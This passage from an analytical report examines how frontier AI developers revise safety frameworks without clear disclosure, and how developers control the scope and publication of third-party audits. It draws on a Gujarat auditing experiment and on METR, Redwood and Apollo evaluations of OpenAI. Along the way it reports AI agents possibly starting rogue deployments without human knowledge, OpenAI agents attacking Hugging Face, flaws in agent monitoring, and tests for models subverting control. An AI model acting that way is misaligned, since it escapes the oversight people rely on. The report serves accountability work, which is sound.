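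Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's account would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction:

| Change | What the developer's account told readers | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Meta replaced "do not release" with "deploy with mitigations" for high-risk models | The changelog stated the change | Announced |
| Microsoft went from discussing improvements to its framework every six months to every twelve | The changelog mentioned "adjusting the update cadence" | Partially announced |
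| Google DeepMind dropped "e.g. 2x" from its threshold for faster AI research | The announcement said DeepMind had "sharpened" its capability levels | Partially announced |
| OpenAI reduced a commitment to enable outside research and government access to a discretionary clause | None of the 12 changelog items mentioned it | Silent |
| Anthropic removed a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards | Nothing | Silent |

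A silent change is thus a material change that the developer's own account doesn't identify. The study gives two rates, because a partial announcement could count either way:

Strict rate = (silent + partially announced) / all material changes

Lenient rate = silent / all material changes

Developers had published an account for eight of the 12 pairs. Those eight pairs contained 392 material changes, of which 140 were announced, 134 partially announced and 118 silent. The strict rate, which counts partially announced changes as unannounced, was 252/392, or 64% (95% confidence interval 59% to 69%), and the lenient rate, which counts only silent changes, was 118/392, or 30% (26% to 35%).

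The other four pairs were all from xAI, which had published no account of any of them. In the latest of these revisions, in June 2026, xAI replaced its numerical MASK threshold with general criteria for acceptable risk.

Across all 12 pairs, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document. This figure excludes 173 new commitments, so it doesn't show that the frameworks became weaker overall. If those are included, the share falls to just under half.

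On the strict reading, developers also left weakenings unannounced more often than strengthenings: 70% of weakenings (including removals and moves) compared with 52% of strengthenings. Zhu does not infer that developers intended to hide anything. The people who write changelogs may simply be keen to describe what they have added.

### How much weight the figures can bear

The author who held the hypothesis also designed the coding rules and settled the disputed cases. No other human coded the commitments independently. Zhu checked the coding by having Claude models repeat it, but models from one family may make the same errors, so their agreement is better evidence of consistency than of accuracy. Claude's developer also wrote two of the eight pairs with an account, and those two supply 165 of the 392 changes. There is no evidence that this biased the coding, but human coders could check.

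The models agreed much more closely on whether a change was material than on whether the developer had announced it. On a sample of 50 commitments, two further Claude models scored only about 0.6 for agreement with the study's announcement codes, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partially announced.

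The lenient rate depended heavily on such decisions. It fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%.

The rates also depend on how finely the researcher divides the text. Suppose a developer weakens a paragraph about security audits and announces only that it has "updated" its security provisions. This counts as one partially announced change if the researcher treats the paragraph as one commitment, and as three if the researcher divides it into three. When Zhu counted whole sections instead, and treated a section as announced if the developer had announced any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

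The difference between weakenings and strengthenings is less certain, and on the lenient reading it almost disappears (33% against 30%). Developers were therefore about as likely to say nothing about a strengthening as about a weakening, but they described weakenings less clearly.

The 18-point gap also depends heavily on one revision. Google DeepMind announced eight of the ten strengthenings in its version 3.1 and none of the six weakenings. Without that revision, the strict rates would be about 69% for weakenings and 59% for strengthenings, and the gap would be about 9 points.

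The exact percentages are uncertain, but it seems that readers who rely on developers' accounts will miss a large share of the material changes. The study had no comparison group, so it is unknown whether developers are worse at disclosing such changes than other regulated companies.

### What a marked-up comparison adds

Anthropic has published a redline, a full marked-up comparison showing every word added or deleted, for five of its revisions. The study's definition of a silent change excludes anything shown in a redline, so the rate of silent changes in these revisions is necessarily zero.

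Zhu tested this on Anthropic's revision from version 3.0 to 3.1, which materially changed five of 61 commitments. The redline marked all five changes. Without the redline, Anthropic's changelog and its entry in the version history left two of the five changes unannounced on the strict reading and one on the lenient reading.

Readers of a redline still have to work out which changes matter. Six of the 15 marked passages in that revision were editorial. If a developer rewrote most of its framework, a redline might mark nearly every line and be almost useless for finding the important changes.

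Anthropic did not publish a redline for its largest revision, from version 2.2 to 3.0. It explained in more than 14,000 words why it had loosened its commitments to act alone, but 58 of the 86 material changes were still unannounced on the strict reading. One partially announced change removed a rule that triggered a full assessment when a model had used at least four times as much effective computing power. Anthropic gave the new schedule for Risk Reports but didn't mention removing this trigger.

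Across the eight pairs, accounts with more separate items tended to leave fewer changes unmentioned, while the length of the account mattered less. With so few pairs, this pattern could easily be due to chance.

### Legal duties to explain a revision

California requires a large developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. In the European Union, signatories of the Code of Practice must assess their frameworks at least every twelve months. They must send each update to the AI Office within five business days, with a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed.

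Zhu argues that a developer can meet either duty without telling readers what it changed. For example, Microsoft wrote in its changelog that it was adjusting the schedule "to align with regulatory obligations", which gives a reason, but readers would not learn from it that the interval had doubled. The EU's requirement to explain "how" the framework changed could support a stricter interpretation, if the AI Office chose to enforce one.

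There is no sign yet that California's law has made revisions clearer. The strict rate was 60% for the three pairs completed before the law took effect in January 2026 and 67% for the five completed afterwards. Eight pairs are too few to show whether the law had any effect.

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change to a commitment, with its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. Microsoft would then have had to write something like "we lengthened the interval from six months to twelve". A redline alone would satisfy the proposal, but a redline with a list would work better, because the list would state the direction of each change and readers could use the redline to find any changes the list omitted.

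Developers would still have some room to argue about what is material, a term California's law uses without defining. They could also hide an important weakening among 80 trivial items. And a list would not show whether a change was sensible, so the duty to justify revisions would still be useful. But a list would take little work, since the developer's staff would have just made the changes, and outsiders could check it without access to confidential information.

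### Auditing against the version in force

The auditor can make a timeline of when the developer tested, approved and released each model, and then judge each decision by the version of the commitments in force at the time.

Suppose a framework requires a full round of evaluations every three months. The developer completes one on 10 January, so the next is due by 10 April. On 20 April it extends the interval to six months, and it completes the next round on 1 July. An auditor who applies the current text finds a gap of less than six months and reports no breach, although the developer missed its deadline under the version in force on 10 April.

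An auditor checking for unannounced changes needs the actual files, because version labels can be unreliable. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer had replaced a file with altered text under the same label or web address. Most of the differences were trivial, but Meta had narrowed its framework so that it no longer covered models that only matched the most capable ones. Anthropic has withdrawn three earlier versions of its compliance framework from its website, so an auditor would have to ask the company for them. Outsiders can keep their own record by saving a dated copy of every framework when it appears.

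Matching decisions to versions of the framework doesn't catch a developer that weakens a commitment before it comes due. If the developer in the example had doubled the interval on 1 April, nine days before the evaluations were due, it would have broken no version of its framework. The auditor also needs to compare each version with the one before, list the material changes and check whether any came shortly before a decision they affected. In this example, the auditor should report both that the developer complied and when it changed the interval.

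## Who controls the audit's scope, payment and publication

An audit report can mislead readers even if the auditor is competent and every sentence in it is true. The developer usually picks the auditor, negotiates the scope, pays the fee and has some say over what the auditor publishes. It can use any of these powers to get a more favourable report.

In the hypothetical case of the manager who published 31% when the model had scored 54%, the developer could limit the audit to the test plan and the final approval, both of which are in order. It could hire a firm that asks few questions and hopes for another contract next year. If the auditor discovered the real score anyway, the developer could remove that finding as confidential and let the auditor publish the rest.

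A developer that can abandon an audit without anyone finding out can keep hiring auditors until one misses the false score. Suppose each auditor has an independent 60% chance of discovering it. If the developer has to accept the first auditor's report, it has a 40% chance of passing. If it can quietly drop an audit that is going badly and hire someone else, its chance of passing within three attempts is 78% (1 − 0.6³), and readers would see only the audit it passed.

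### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year randomised experiment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, to test how much these arrangements matter (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports the readings to the regulator. The plant normally chooses and pays the auditor.

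Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one cost around 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. At those prices, many auditors were presumably skipping some of the measurements.

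The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers changed the system in four ways:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year, which covered the average cost of the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without announcing their visits.
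- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at a sample of the other plants, where the auditors didn't expect it. Across all pollutants, the approximate results were:

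| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the repeat visits | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

The reform therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old system, auditors had also tended to report figures just inside the limit. For one air pollutant, 73% of their readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the repeat readings. The researchers concluded that auditors were making up data to show plants as narrowly compliant.

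Under the old system, a favourable report gave the regulator little information. Of all readings, 44% were actually over the limit. If auditors never reported a compliant reading as a violation, about 34% of the readings they reported as compliant were also over the limit (29 ÷ 85). Under the reformed system, the same calculation gives about 39% of all readings and 8% of those reported as compliant.

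Some audit firms worked under both systems at once (15 of the 34 active in the second year). They reported higher pollution at plants in the reformed system than at plants in the other, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

Plants in the reformed system also cut their pollution. In a survey about six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. The dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator, made most of the reductions.

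The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed, though they have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. They also caution that the results may not apply to other sectors. An AI evaluator with a public reputation may have more to lose from a false report than a small environmental firm, but it also has far fewer potential clients, so offending one is riskier.

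Auditors in Gujarat were supposed to measure pollution themselves, and checking results this way should be harder to game than checking procedures. Many still reported falsely low readings because they depended on the plants they audited for work. An AI developer that lets its auditor rerun evaluations might therefore gain little credibility if the auditor depends on it for future work.

### The terms of METR's Frontier Risk Report

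AI evaluators depend on developers for access as well as money, and a developer that dislikes an evaluator's conclusions can refuse access next time.

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR disclosed in the report that each company could withdraw silently at any point before approving the release of any of its non-public information. Readers therefore cannot tell from the list of four participants whether a fifth company joined and withdrew.

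The companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR committed to telling readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It said that nothing important to those conclusions was missing, except where noted in the report, but acknowledged that companies had removed some interesting supporting details.

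METR wrote that its need for good working relationships had influenced the silent exit and how hard it pushed back on redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Dropping claims that can't be defended is good practice, but an evaluator that needs the company's cooperation may also set a higher standard for criticism than for praise.

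However, the companies had no right to approve the public report. This was an improvement, because METR had previously had to submit certain evaluation reports for approval. The companies received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy. METR also published the unwelcome conclusion that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments.

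### The pilot at OpenAI

Later in 2026, METR accepted tighter limits on publication in return for deeper access. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI systems, examined how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each organisation sent one researcher. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and they worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building.

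METR and Redwood found flaws and described them to OpenAI in a 61-page report. The public received only a broad summary, which OpenAI had the right to redact. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose anything OpenAI redacted. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

OpenAI had a good reason to keep the details of an unfixed flaw secret, since they could help someone exploit it. That reason is weaker once the flaw is fixed, although a full description might still reveal how the monitoring works.

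A company can also narrow an investigation by limiting its length. When three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigated OpenAI after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, they initially had two days on site and eventually six, according to Mother Jones's *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Mother Jones's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the researchers themselves reported these limits.

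### Apollo Research's dispute with OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that independent evaluators would have access like an employee's. The first agreements, with four organisations, followed in November. Under one of them, six people from Apollo Research would work inside OpenAI for four months, as described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They would assess four claims about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine efforts to align or control it:

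1. Training did not encourage subversion.
2. Strong tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI was using them internally.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a newsletter post by thezvi, gives Apollo's publication terms in full. They are better for readers than the summer pilot's terms. Apollo will publish two reports, including a list of the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

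The terms on talking to staff are more restrictive. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can tell readers so. Employees need OpenAI's prior approval to talk freely with Apollo. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

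This is a serious weakness in a check meant to detect concealment. Tips expose far more fraud than external audits do, and an employee who wants to report a misdescribed result probably won't if the company will hear about it first. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

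Apollo and OpenAI disputed the scope publicly in early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI was not giving the access it had promised and was limiting the assessment to part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access OpenAI planned to give. Chen said that the evaluators had the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was disappointed that Meinke had tried to influence decisions while talks were under way.

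Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), which relays TechCrunch's reporting, notes that neither side had publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused. Outsiders therefore can't tell exactly where the limit lies. OpenAI had planned Apollo's work in two stages, so the disagreement may partly be about when Apollo gets the rest of its access.

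The scope strongly affects what Apollo can conclude. Records from a training run are good evidence on the first claim, but they can't show whether a model attempted subversion later, when OpenAI's staff were using it. Nightingale, a nonprofit AI safety group, predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. That would be disappointing after four months, but far better than a report that assessed one claim and left readers to assume the other three were fine.

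The terms of the three engagements differ most in what readers can learn about missing material:

| | Frontier Risk Report | METR and Redwood pilot | Apollo engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| What the public gets | A full report, which the companies could not veto | A broad summary of a 61-page report | Two reports |
| What the company may remove | Non-public information about itself | Sensitive information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
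| What evaluators may tell readers about redactions | Whether they were highly relevant to the conclusions | Nothing without OpenAI's agreement | How they affect the conclusions |

OpenAI offered different terms to each of its November assessors. According to Mother Jones, Transluce had access only to the models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI had approved. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. ITPro reports that Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish its findings. A reader who knows only that "four independent evaluators" examined OpenAI would miss these differences.

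### What evaluation reports omit about the evaluators

METR and Apollo have disclosed a good deal about their own limits, which was unusual until recently. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI systems from 2023 to early 2025, some by developers and some by outside evaluators. It scored each report on nine items, from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive).

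The reports explained fairly well what the evaluators had tested, with an average score of 1.25. They gave much less of the information that would help a reader judge the evaluators' independence. Only seven reports specified the access, computing power or time the evaluators had, with an average score of 0.35. Only three covered how the developer or evaluator chose the people involved, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, with an average of 0.15. Even those three mostly gave these details for people hired to take the tests for comparison with the model, not for the evaluators.

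All three were developers' own reports, two from Google and one from Cohere. None of the seven reports by outside evaluators (METR, Apollo and the UK and US government institutes) scored anything on this item. This gap is striking because readers of outside evaluations most need to know who chose and paid the evaluator.

Staufer and colleagues scored only whether a report contained the information, so a low score doesn't mean that the evaluation was poor or the evaluator biased. They also caution that their simple scale misses a lot of detail. They propose an "audit card", a standard account of who the auditors are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how they were selected and paid, and who reviewed the work. The card would also state what would make the findings out of date, such as further training of the model, which none of the reports they examined did.

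An audit card would have shown readers many of the restrictions in the OpenAI engagements. It would not stop a developer from imposing such restrictions, and Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that someone would still have to check that the card was accurate.

### Whether developers respond to the findings

Developers also keep some control after publication because they can usually ignore the report. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, looked for public evidence that companies act on outside findings. The researchers, one of whom also worked on the audit cards proposal, collected 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026.

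They classified 179 findings as significant risks. For 154 of these (86%), they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. To count, a response had to be a concrete step, such as a change to the model or a new safeguard, that the company explicitly linked to the finding.

This definition is strict, and the true share of findings that companies ignored is probably lower than 86%. A company might announce a fix without crediting the evaluator, or fix a problem without announcing it, sometimes with good reason if the problem is a security flaw. But outsiders can't distinguish a quiet fix from no fix, so the figure is a fair measure of how often they can't confirm that an evaluation led to any change.

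The researchers found some government policy response to only 40 of 211 adverse findings, and only one of the 40 involved binding action. They suggest borrowing formal procedures for response and follow-up from sectors such as food, drugs and finance. For example, a company might have to publish its response to each finding by a deadline and let the evaluator check the fix. METR and Redwood's summer pilot did not include this check.

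### The case for developer control

Developers have sound reasons to want some control, because evaluators who can read source code and training data could take a company's most valuable secrets to a competitor, even unintentionally. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that this worry dominated negotiations in October 2026, when companies and evaluators discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

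Security is another reason to limit auditors' access, because each extra person with access to a model's weights is one more person an attacker could bribe or hack. Broad access also requires money and staff time, and a developer knows better than an outsider which documents are relevant. Developers might refuse voluntary audits if they could not protect confidential material. METR might have attracted fewer than four companies to its pilot if companies could not leave silently.

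Commercially sensitive information often overlaps with the evidence needed to judge a risk. A developer's training methods can be both its most valuable secret and the best evidence on whether a model learned to hide its reasoning. A developer that decides alone what is confidential can therefore remove damaging evidence, even in good faith.

Anthropic's chief executive said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI endorsed editorial independence days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish.

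Anthropic disputed that this was true of all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve full reports and said evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. METR and Redwood did not have that freedom in their summer pilot.

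Anthropic understandably distinguishes between new and established evaluators, since it has more reason to trust those it knows. But this gives new firms a reason to please Anthropic until they have earned their independence, much as the Gujarat auditors had a reason to please the clients they wanted to keep.

### Separating the auditor from the developer

The Gujarat reforms suggest several ways to reduce these conflicts without making everything public. A regulator or an independent fund could choose the auditor and pay a fee that covers the full cost of the work. Developers could finance the fund through a fixed levy, so none of them would be paying for a particular conclusion. The researchers in Gujarat raised the money for the experiment themselves, so a permanent scheme would need another source of funding.

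Random assignment would be harder to copy because Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, while only a handful of organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and some of them already work for several developers. If companies barred evaluators from working for two of them at once, a regulator would have even fewer to choose from. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the relationship between evaluators and companies as lopsided. That imbalance is unlikely to change while companies decide who gets access.

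Repeat measurements need only a second evaluator. If an auditor falsifies ten results and a second team rechecks a random 20% of all the auditor's results, the team has an 89% chance of rechecking at least one false result (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If only one result is false, the chance is 20%. Because a release may depend on one or two scores, the second team should recheck every score that could change the decision and sample the rest.

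McCaslin and colleagues recommend that a third party see the sensitive details of a developer's tests. That third party could also judge the redactions in an audit report and tell readers whether the missing material affects the conclusion. Anthropic's policy gives outside reviewers of its Risk Reports a similar task.

Evaluators could also announce each audit when it begins, including its scope and the questions it should answer. If the company then withdrew or narrowed the scope, readers would know that an audit had started and what it had failed to cover. Some companies might refuse these terms, and as long as outside audits remain voluntary, an evaluator may have to choose between a weaker agreement and no access.
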